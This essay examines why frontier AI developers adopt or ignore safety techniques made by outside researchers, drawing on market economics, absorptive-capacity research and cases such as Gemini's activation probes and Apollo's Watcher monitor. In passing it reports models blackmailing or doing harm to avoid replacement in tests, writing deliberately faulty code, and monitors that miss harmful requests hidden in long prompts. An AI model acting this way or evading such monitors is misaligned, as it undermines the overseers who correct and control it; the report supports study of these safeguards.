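# Frontier AI developers as the few buyers of safety techniques made by others

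## Who makes safety techniques and who can use them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ their own safety researchers, but universities, nonprofits, government institutes and smaller firms do much of the work on making AI less dangerous. Any of these organizations may develop a safety technique, which is a method of training, running or monitoring a model so that it does less harm. The technique makes a leading model safer only if the company that owns the model uses it.

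The definition of a frontier model is partly a matter of convention. California's law SB 53 (2025) defines it as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later adjustments to the model, and defines a "large" frontier developer as one whose group revenues passed $500 million in the previous year. Fixed thresholds soon become outdated in this field, and the legislature has ordered a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year. Under any definition, few organisations can afford to develop a frontier model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

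### How a developer builds a model

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them little by little over a huge number of examples. It happens in several stages, and different kinds of safety techniques are applied at different stages.

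Developers first gather and clean an enormous amount of text, images and code, much of it from the internet. During pretraining, the model learns general patterns from this data, which a language model does mainly by predicting the next word. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. The simplest safety technique at this stage is to filter the data, for instance by removing detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus, so that the model is less likely to learn them. A newer approach, described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), keeps unsafe documents in the training data and attaches written reflections to them.

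Midtraining comes between pretraining and the final stage of training. The model still learns to predict text, but from documents that the developer has selected or written for a purpose. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) notes that this stage uses far less data than pretraining, though usually more than the final stage. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different documents explaining a taste in cheese. One set attributed the taste to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, which included remarks such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, which the conversations had never covered, and the second leaned towards pro-American positions in politics.

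The same team also tried the method on a test in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. Midtraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning cut one model's rate of harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent, while a strong version of fine-tuning alone cut it only to 48 per cent. In a second model, midtraining's advantage shrank when the fine-tuning data grew very large, so midtraining may matter less to a company that can afford plenty of both.

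Most safety training happens during post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns the base model into a product. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. When the rewards are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. To make a model safer, developers typically reward it for refusing harmful requests, such as a request for help poisoning someone.

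The finished model then becomes part of a larger system, and some safety techniques operate entirely in the layer around the model. A filter is a program that reads user inputs or model outputs and blocks whatever looks dangerous. A monitor watches the model's activity and alerts staff or cuts off access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, treats training as one line of defence and this outer layer as another, meant to limit the damage even if training has failed. Developers can also use the outer layer before they release a model to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sealed-off computing environments for models still under research and close monitoring of the models that OpenAI's own staff use.

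### Why weights are harder to change than filters

All users of a model rely on the same weights, whatever their language or task. Training on new safety examples changes many of those weights at once, so a change meant to improve refusals may worsen the model's arithmetic or Portuguese, and the developer has to check for such damage before release. A filter is separate software, so engineers can apply it to one kind of prompt, revise it, and switch it off if it misfires, all without changing the model.

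Rohin Shah, who leads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the company mostly fixes problems in deployed models without changing the weights, because the weights are "the thing that is most constrained". Shah also conceded that a filter outside the model cannot solve everything. A filter may catch a recipe for nerve gas, but it has very little to detect when a model deliberately writes slightly faulty code.

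Early changes to a model's weights are riskier for the developer than later ones, because a mistake in pretraining may not be found until after weeks of expensive computing. OpenAI researchers say in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) that they studied midtraining rather than pretraining partly because its risks are easier to remove in advance, which makes a developer more likely to adopt it. They acknowledge that earlier changes might last longer. An outside researcher who works on pretraining may therefore produce a more durable technique that developers are less likely to adopt.

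### Techniques and evaluations

Some safety research produces evaluations, which measure a model but don't make it safer. Evaluations help a developer see where a technique is needed and whether it has worked. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first ran a live assessment of this sort during training with its Claude 4 models. One of the problems it found was a readiness to take harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer, in fictional dilemmas. Fixing this required a change in training.

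The distinction between techniques and evaluations matters for adoption because they require different things from the developer. An outsider who can send prompts to a model can run many evaluations without the developer's help, but the developer's own staff must make any changes to the model's training or to the filters run around it. One research group may produce both kinds of work. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, for use in a training technique, and also used multiple-choice questions to evaluate how a model would behave in similar situations.

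### The outsiders, and how their work travels

An outside researcher is a person or organisation that develops safety techniques but isn't employed by a frontier developer. University groups are the most familiar kind. They publish papers, often with code, and commonly experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in California, can work on a single problem for years without having to teach or sell anything. Government institutes have official standing, but not necessarily the power to compel developers to act. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested and studied frontier models for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements and offers expertise instead. Private companies sell services such as data labelling and security testing, and some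 of them also develop safety methods.

Fellowship programmes blur the line between a developer's employees and outside researchers. Li and Wichers did their work on midtraining in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Anthropic staff as co-authors and advisers. The team ran its experiments on openly available Llama and Qwen models, much as a university group would have, and released its paper and code publicly. Such fellows have some of an employee's access or influence but no permanent place in the company.

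Most of this work reaches developers free of charge, as papers, code, datasets or conversations, and sometimes it is only a way of thinking. In the full interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control as probably the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind so far. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its owners. Shah explained that the company had always intended to monitor its models, but Redwood gave it a framework for judging how well monitoring works, and in particular a distinction between models that can be trusted to monitor others and models that need to be monitored. Google DeepMind didn't have to buy a licence to use these ideas, so there is no sale to record, and researchers who give their ideas away may never find out who uses them.

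### The adoption ladder

Adoption here means lasting use of a technique in models that a developer deploys or uses internally. Reading about a technique or trying it does not count as adoption. A developer's involvement with a technique can be pictured as a ladder with five rungs.

| Rung | What the developer has done | What an outsider may see |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Staff have read the work or talked to its makers | A citation, or a mention in a talk |
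| Replicated | Staff have reproduced the result, perhaps on a small model | Nothing, unless they publish |
| Tested at full scale | Engineers have tried it on a model of the size and kind that the company deploys, with realistic training around it | Nothing, unless they publish |
| Shipped | A model in actual use includes the technique | Perhaps a line in the documents released with the model |
| Kept | Later models include it as well | Very little, if the company drops it quietly |

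OpenAI's test of a dataset from Tice and colleagues gives a rare view of a frontier developer trying out a safety technique made by others. Tice and colleagues had found that training on documents about misbehaving AI makes a model more inclined to misbehave, and that documents about well-behaved AI may do the opposite. OpenAI researchers tried the free dataset on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, using a process that imitated the company's production training.

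On the multiple-choice questions from the original work, the three copies scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had reported. The effect was weaker on more realistic tests. In most of the chat tests, the copy trained on good examples scored about the same as the copy trained on bad ones. When the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI had noticed the technique, replicated it and tested it at close to full scale, but on this evidence it went no further. The test was limited, since OpenAI's team left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents and tried only one type of document. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed and cites other work in which the benefits of a related method survived later reinforcement learning.

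The top rung should be separate because opinion in the field changes quickly. Shah recalled in the same interview that two or three years earlier people had liked the idea of adding alignment research to pretraining data, so that models would be better at helping with it. The prevailing view has since shifted towards filtering such material out, for fear that a model might learn to behave badly from it or study the precautions against such behaviour. A company that had adopted the first idea would now have good reason to reverse it.

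A developer may cite a safety technique without using it. Suppose a university group publishes a training method, called Lantern, that makes models admit their mistakes more often. A year later, a developer releases a model that admits its mistakes more often, and the accompanying report cites the Lantern paper among "related approaches". The group tells its funders that the company uses Lantern. That may be true, but the citation would look the same if one employee had merely read the paper, if a team had tried the method and dropped it because the model began apologising for correct answers, or if the company had reached the same result by its own method. Anyone can read the citation, but outsiders usually have no way to check how the company built its model.

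Outside researchers cannot rely on disclosure law to learn whether developers use their techniques. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, along with the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. It does not require them to list their training techniques or say where each one came from, and it lets them redact trade secrets. Voluntary publication is also patchy. A former employee quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described OpenAI's review of research before publication as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments mostly concerned appearances. This is one anonymous account of one company, but researchers who expect such a review may never start a project that would have shown outsiders what became of their work.

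The adoption problem is that a few companies decide whether safety techniques made elsewhere reach the most capable models, and a technique can stall at any stage without its makers learning where or why. Four proposed explanations are that developers have limited capacity to absorb outside work, that their staff undervalue outside ideas, that outsiders can't make techniques that fit because the models are closed, and that competition makes adoption too great a disadvantage.

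## What changes when only a few companies can use a technique

Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony and a market with a few buyers an oligopsony. The textbook monopsonist is a mine that employs everybody in a remote valley. Suppose the mine has 100 workers at $20 an hour, and the next one will come only for $20.10. If everyone must get the same wage, hiring that worker costs the mine $30.10 an hour, because it pays $20.10 to the newcomer and ten cents more to each of the others. The mine therefore hires fewer people and pays them less than it would if it had to compete for workers. The effect is weaker in an oligopsony, where workers can threaten to leave for another employer.

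For some of what they buy, frontier developers are an oligopsony, a small group of buyers with power over sellers. A company that sells security testing for the most capable models has very few customers, and they can push its prices down. Oligopsony theory fits safety techniques less well, because most outside researchers give their techniques away, so there is no price to push down. Several developers can also use the same technique at once, whereas a miner can't work the same shift for two employers.

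The developers have power because they decide which techniques get used. "Concentrated buyer base" describes this situation better than "monopsony", since it covers any market with few possible users, whether or not they pay. A good method can end up with no users at all, which is a different harm from the low pay miners receive under a monopsony. The concentration may also draw researchers towards whatever those few companies are known to like.

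### How many buyers there are

The shortest list of buyers is the six companies whose executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and report to a board committee.

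In December the White House published deadlines for the six, now naming SpaceX as Musk's company. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls a month later. The promises are voluntary and let the companies choose the techniques, so the accord is better evidence of who the buyers are than of what they will adopt. The list is incomplete even for America, because the heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’* (2026).

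A longer list comes from frontier safety policies, in which companies explain how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025: the six later signatories, plus Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. All twelve policies mention safeguards for deployed models, so each company could conceivably use an outside filter or monitor.

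Twenty companies had promised to write a frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six that had not yet published one: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. The twenty don't include two other important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

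The number of companies with frontier AI safety policies more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), but a company can publish a policy without being a frontier developer. Writing a policy costs far less than training a leading model, and several of the twelve companies with policies don't train models near the top of the field. An outside researcher who wants a technique used in the most capable models probably has five or six American companies and a few Chinese ones to persuade.

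These companies don't readily copy even one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, and those practices were public and free to imitate. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies actually do, but they suggest that publishing a good idea isn't enough to spread it, even in a very small industry. The study also found that most companies, when discussing how to prevent a loss of control over AI, described open research directions instead of working safeguards, which leaves room for outside techniques if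 the companies will adopt them.

### Why ideas are hard to sell

Ideas are hard to sell even when there are many buyers. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described what later became known as the disclosure paradox. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without having it, but by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". A researcher with a new way of catching a model that deliberately writes faulty code would face this problem. A developer has no reason to pay until the researcher explains the method, but once the developer's engineers understand it, they can build it themselves.

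Arrow thought legal protection helps only a little, because any productive use of an idea reveals part of it and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. An inventor can also keep an idea secret and be its only user, but Arrow pointed out that this may not be worth much, since others may be better placed to exploit it. This is especially true for a safety researcher who has no frontier model to use the idea on. A small market makes the paradox worse. If one of 200 possible customers steals the idea, the seller still has 199 others to approach, but a seller with only five has shown it to a fifth of the market after a single meeting.

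Giving the technique away avoids the problem of getting paid for it. Arrow thought free distribution was efficient once an idea exists, because passing it on costs very little. But someone else must then pay for the research, and for safety techniques that is often a charity or a government.

The other half of the paradox applies even to a free technique, because a developer doesn't know what the technique is worth until it has tried it. A serious trial takes staff and computing power. For instance, OpenAI trained three copies of a model to try Tice and colleagues' free documents. Arrow expected buyers who can't judge an item in advance to rely on the average value of similar items in the past. A developer that has tried ten academic methods and kept one will reasonably expect little of the eleventh, even if it is excellent.

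### Investments that suit only one buyer

Some techniques must be adapted to a particular developer's systems at high cost, which exposes the supplier to what economists call hold-up. Suppose a small company could spend $2 million adapting a monitor to one developer's internal software. The finished monitor would be worth $3 million to that developer and $200,000 to anybody else. It would be worth building, since its value to the developer exceeds its cost by $1 million. But once the company has spent the money, it can get at most $200,000 by selling to someone else. If the two sides evenly split the $2.8 million gained by making a deal, the company receives $1.6 million in total and loses $400,000. A company that foresees this won't build the monitor.

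If a second developer could use the same monitor and offered $2.5 million for it, the small company could refuse anything less from the first. A contract signed in advance might also solve the problem, but it is hard to write when neither side knows how well the monitor will work.

Researchers who publish their work for free have no price to renegotiate, but they can still lose the time they put in. A doctoral student may spend two years on a training method that fits one developer's process, only for the developer to change that process. Researchers can avoid this risk by designing for models in general, but a method that suits every model moderately well may not suit any production system well enough for a developer to ship it.

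The economist David Teece examined the related puzzle of why inventors so often lose to imitators. The British company EMI introduced its CAT scanner, a machine that builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, in the United States in 1973. It lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece explains such outcomes partly by how easily others can copy an invention and partly by who owns its complementary assets. These are the other things an invention needs to succeed, such as factories, a sales force and repair services.

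An inventor with strong patents or a well-kept secret can license the invention or take the time to build the complementary assets it lacks. Teece cites Universal Oil Products, a research company that developed refining processes for the oil industry. When copying is easy, the owners of the complementary assets tend to profit more than the inventor. Teece describes the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best way to allocate resources, as almost impossible to protect. A published safety technique is similarly hard to protect, and the developer has all the complementary assets, which are the chips, the training data, the model and the customers.

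EMI's defeat was bad for EMI, but patients still got their scanners. A safety researcher who cares about use rather than profit could be content with the same result. But rival manufacturers wanted to sell scanners because hospitals wanted to buy them. Developers have no such incentive to adopt a technique that makes a model safer without making it easier to sell, and they may fear that adopting it would delay them and help their rivals.

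Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation*, likewise argue that what an innovator earns depends mainly on legal protection and on who owns the specialised complementary assets. Joshua Gans and Scott Stern, who studied the market for ideas in the early 2000s, considered what happens when both factors favour established companies. Inventors then have to rely on those companies' reputation for fair dealing. Having few buyers may help here, because five developers that deal with the same researchers every year have more reason to treat them fairly than 200 strangers would. When developers don't pay for a technique, fair treatment might mean giving credit, reporting the results of a trial, or explaining why the technique failed.

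A powerful buyer can also help a supplier innovate, by paying for tests that a small buyer couldn't afford or by showing the supplier a problem that exists only at large scale. Some recent work by Apollo Research, a British organisation known for testing whether AI models deceive people, is an example. *From Research to Product* describes two pilot projects in which Apollo looked for weaknesses in developers' monitoring systems. The first, reported in July 2026, tested the system that decides whether Anthropic's coding agent may take its next action. The second, in September, tested OpenAI's equivalent, and OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the flaws Apollo found. Through the pilots, Apollo learned about monitors that hardly anyone else operates. But two pilots can't show whether large buyers encourage innovation overall, and in both cases Apollo was testing a developer's technique rather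 than supplying its own.

### The arithmetic of a small market

A technique can be much more likely to go unused when it has few potential buyers. Suppose each of *n* companies adopts it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none adopts it is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10 per cent, that chance is 59 per cent with five companies and less than one in a billion with 200.

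Real companies don't decide independently. They read the same papers and employ one another's former staff. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's hesitation may justify another's. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all the companies have some shared reason to refuse, and they otherwise decide as before, every figure is halved.

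| Possible users | At least one adopts, if decisions are independent | At least one adopts, with a 50% chance of a shared refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 12 | 72% | 36% |
| 20 | 88% | 44% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 50% |

In the smallest market, the fall from 41 to 20 per cent comes mostly from the shared obstacle lowering each company's chance of adopting from 10 to 5 per cent. Five independent companies with a 5 per cent chance each would have only a 23 per cent chance of including an adopter. In the largest market, the fall comes from the companies refusing together. Two hundred independent companies would almost certainly include an adopter even at 5 per cent each, but with a shared obstacle the chance can't rise above 50 per cent, however many companies there are. A researcher facing such an obstacle, which is sometimes that the technique doesn't work, should try to remove it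 before approaching more companies.

Having more companies in a market raises the chance that at least one will adopt a technique, but doesn't in itself raise the share of AI use that the technique is expected to cover. If all companies are the same size and each has a 10 per cent chance of adopting, the expected coverage is 10 per cent whether there are five companies or 200. With 200, actual coverage will usually be close to that figure, while with five it will most often be zero and otherwise at least 20 per cent. The larger market also has the advantage that one early adopter can show the other 199 companies that a technique is practical.

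Concentration is much better for a researcher who can persuade developers to adopt a technique. If three companies account for 40, 25 and 15 per cent of frontier model use, convincing all three would protect 80 per cent of use. In a market of 200 equal companies, the researcher would have to convince 160 to protect the same share.

The White House accord shows how quickly a small group of companies can act. Stan, citing reports in Semafor and Politico, traces it to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support, and six companies had signed within days. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, as Mascellino reports. If the companies endorse an outside technique at those meetings, it could reach most leading American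 models at once, but if they settle on something else, its makers may lose several potential buyers at the same time.

Agreeing on a short text that names no techniques is much easier than changing how a model is trained. The speed of the accord is therefore weak evidence of how fast the same companies could adopt a particular method.

### Users other than the frontier developers

Some safety techniques have many more possible users, including people who work with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can fine-tune such a model on safer examples, put a filter around it, or study its internal workings, all without asking its maker. Li and colleagues' midtraining experiments relied on this freedom.

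However, each of these users changes only their own copy. A hospital that makes its copy of Qwen more cautious does not change the millions of others, and a criminal can leave the safeguards out. Only the original developer can build a technique into the version that everyone downloads, though a determined user with the weights may still be able to undo it. The makers of open-weight models are therefore important buyers too. Outside researchers can try a technique on many open-weight models, but a few companies still decide whether most users get it.

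Companies that use AI agents are a larger and more promising group of customers. A bank whose coding agent can delete a database has its own reasons to want a monitor, whatever the agent's developer thinks. Apollo Research made this market part of its strategy in January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors, set up a separate product team, and reserved a board seat for a director with a special mandate to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, is the first to hold that seat.

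Apollo continues to evaluate models for frontier developers. Its product team is prioritizing companies that lead in building or using agents, before adapting its tools for a broader market.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues for this strategy. *The case for AGI safety products* defines such products as ones that are profitable and also meaningfully improve the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Hobbhahn thinks the suitable fields are evaluations, the monitoring and control of agents, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), computer security, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Example companies include Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, and the AI Underwriting Company, which offers standards and insurance.

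Hobbhahn's case depends on safety work carrying over from today's systems to future ones, and from one problem to another. If very capable future systems grow out of today's, tools for testing and monitoring today's agents will remain useful. Few customers worry that an AI system is secretly working against its developer, but many worry about leaked passwords. A company that learns to build a reliable monitor for leaks may be able to adapt it to catch deception.

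Selling to many customers would also bring in data about real failures and money for computing. Hobbhahn expects that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. The market might be large, since IT security is 5–10 per cent the size of the IT market.

The comparison with IT security also points to a weakness, because companies buy security software mainly to prevent their own losses. A bank will pay to stop an agent from deleting its database, but has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would harm the whole world. Market demand will therefore be strongest for preventing more ordinary failures, and the benefit for extreme risks depends heavily on the second kind of carry-over. Hobbhahn accepts that this carry-over is a crucial assumption, that many areas of safety research would gain nothing from having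 to make a profit, and that commercial pressure can distract a company from the central problem.

Another objection is that a good monitor makes agents more useful to businesses, and so makes powerful agents more profitable to develop. A small supplier of monitors probably adds little to the work of the many engineers improving the models, but the objection becomes stronger as the product becomes more successful.

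Apollo's Watcher is an early example of what outsiders can offer without a developer's help. When Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced it in February, Watcher analysed records of what agents had done and alerted people to more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code. Apollo planned to have it block actions before they happened, and the later version described in Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* blocks dangerous ones. A programmer installs it alongside Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and it scores each action as the agent works. It normally lets the agent read a file without interruption, but interrupts an attempt to send a secret to a public website.

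Watcher avoids some of the difficulties that Arrow and Teece described. Customers can judge it by trying it, without learning how to build it, because in the standard set-up the scoring runs on Apollo's computers. One product also serves users of competing agents, so the work isn't tied to a single buyer.

Apollo still depends on the developers because Watcher attaches to their coding agents, and a developer could change its agent in a way that made this harder. Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own monitoring systems, which they can build directly into their products. It isn't clear yet whether the wider market will pay for Watcher. Apollo offers it for free, so its popularity alone wouldn't show that it meets the second half of Hobbhahn's definition.

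A safety technique's potential buyers depend mainly on where it acts. Filters, action monitors, access controls and testing tools operate outside the model, so any company that runs an agent can install them. Interpretability tools that read a model's internal signals need its weights, so they work only on open-weight models unless a developer cooperates. Only the maker of a closed model can apply data filtering, midtraining or post-training to it.

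Only the developer can apply protections against a model that the public can't yet use. A bank can monitor the coding agent it rents, but not an unreleased model that a developer's staff are using to write code for that model's successor. An outside technique can help there only if someone at the developer has time to try it.

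## How much outside work a developer can take in

To use an outside technique, a developer needs staff who can understand it and have time to fit it into a working product. Management researchers call this ability absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who introduced the term, defined it in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use.

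### Why a firm's own research helps it use other people's

In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company's research also teaches it to use discoveries made elsewhere, whereas economists had usually thought of research as a way to make discoveries. A chemistry journal costs little, but a firm without chemists can't do much with it. Cohen and Levinthal thought that firms, like people, learn new things more easily when they already know something related. A firm that neglects a young field may not notice when it becomes valuable, and catching up by then is expensive.

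Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, combining figures on research spending with a survey of laboratory managers. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it when outside knowledge is useful but hard to absorb. The results broadly matched this prediction. Firms tended to spend more on research, relative to sales, when the relevant outside knowledge came from basic sciences such as physics than when it came from applied fields, whose results are closer to what a factory needs. In some industries, firms even seemed to do more research when rivals could easily learn from one another, although the usual prediction was that copying would discourage it. However, the study measured spending and did not observe firms absorbing knowledge, so its results fit the theory but don't show how the learning happened.

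They also argued that a firm's capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know. Someone has to follow outside work and explain it to the colleagues who could use it, and those colleagues need enough background to understand it. At an AI developer, the safety researchers who read outside papers often depend on other teams to change the training process or the software that runs the model.

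### Understanding a technique and shipping it

In a 2002 review, Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into potential and realised capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity is the ability to adapt that knowledge and build it into products. A firm can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, a hospital's doctors may read every new trial without the wards changing their routines.

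Frontier developers could take in a lot of outside safety work because they employ many of the field's researchers. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that their team at Google DeepMind advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. A team this involved in outside research is unlikely to miss a good method because nobody there understood it, though staff may still undervalue outside ideas for other reasons. The team can also tell when to give up on a method. It once focused on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal signals into readable parts, but moved most of its effort elsewhere after mainly negative results on practical tasks.

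Capacity seems scarcer in practice. Shah and Farquhar say that their team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day alignment problems, partly because they took so much effort. The team now concentrates on "landing things in production", and one of its newer groups works closely with the Gemini teams to get its projects into the model.

Research on the wider industry shows a similar gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems at companies. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, and toolkits and guidelines had spread, but many people still lacked training, support from their organisation, or tools that suited their daily work. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. They also covered fairness, privacy and many other topics besides the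 severe risks that concern frontier developers, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for claims about a particular company.

Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin added in 1998 that absorptive capacity depends on the pair of organisations involved. In research alliances between drug companies and biotechnology firms, they found that similarities between the partners predicted learning better than the learner's research spending did. A drug company might therefore learn easily from one biotechnology firm but hardly at all from another.

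AI developers may differ in the same way, because their models acquire safety behaviour at different stages of training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes fine-tuning pretrained versions of two Gemini models on example answers, without the later reinforcement learning. To the team's surprise, these versions performed very similarly to the finished products on most safety tests. An outside dataset of good answers might therefore suit Gemini well but do little for a model that gets its safety behaviour mainly from reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind warns against assuming that the finding holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

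### One model with a hundred requirements

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah explained why shipping is so difficult. Gemini has to meet many requirements with one set of weights, such as following instructions, behaving safely, responding quickly and speaking many languages. Shah guessed that there are about 100 such requirements, and a change made for safety can interfere with any of the others.

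Small risks can add up quickly. Suppose a change to the weights has a 1 per cent chance of damaging each of 100 requirements, independently of the others. The chance that it leaves all of them intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A filter outside the model that can affect only ten of the requirements, with the same risk to each, has about a 90 per cent chance of leaving them all intact.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at once because each takes so long. Shah therefore suggested that outsiders think of the companies as apathetic, although it would be more complete to call them well motivated and overloaded. The limit Shah described can be called implementation capacity, meaning the number of changes a developer can build, test and ship in one model cycle. Shah's team knows what to do, and its bottleneck is implementation.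 It now needs fewer people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it, and more who will "do the obvious thing and land it", often software engineers.

Shah was speaking personally, about one company, and insiders may prefer to blame inaction on difficulty rather than lack of will. Anthropic has given a partly similar account. It needed several months to develop a remedy for the blackmail seen in its tests, because it wanted to understand the cause before changing the training. It has deliberately left some problems alone, such as whistleblowing by its models, because it hasn't invested in the same kind of analysis. This supports Shah's claim that careful fixes are slow. However, Anthropic spent those months working out what to do, whereas Shah said Google DeepMind's difficulty came after that stage.

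### How probes got into Gemini

Google's use of activation probes is the best-documented case of a published safety idea reaching a frontier model. As a language model processes a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to predict, for instance, whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

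Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information a network contains. Other researchers, including some at Anthropic, later turned probes into safety monitors. The designs were public, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that they failed under conditions Gemini encounters in use.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over the whole prompt. For a prompt of *n* tokens, its output is

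(1/*n*) × (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ),

where **x**₁ is the list of activations for the first token and **w** is a list of weights learned from examples. If the output passes a chosen threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack.

Kramár and colleagues trained this probe on short prompts and tested it on very long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, so the team placed harmful requests before, after or within long stretches of ordinary code. The probe missed 99.13 per cent of these attacks, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average taken over hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. The attention probe, a more sophisticated published design, learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still missed 87.88 per cent.

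Training the attention probe on long prompts as well solved most of the problem, reducing misses to 1.34 per cent. But the activations for long prompts didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The team therefore looked for a design that could learn from short prompts alone.

One option was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so that harmless text couldn't dilute the harmful part. This caught nearly all the long attacks, but some versions raised far too many false alarms, in the worst case on 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. The team chose a design that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result, so a harmful sentence still stands out but a single odd token has less influence. Although its training data included no long prompts, this probe missed only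 3.03 per cent of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23 per cent of long harmless prompts.

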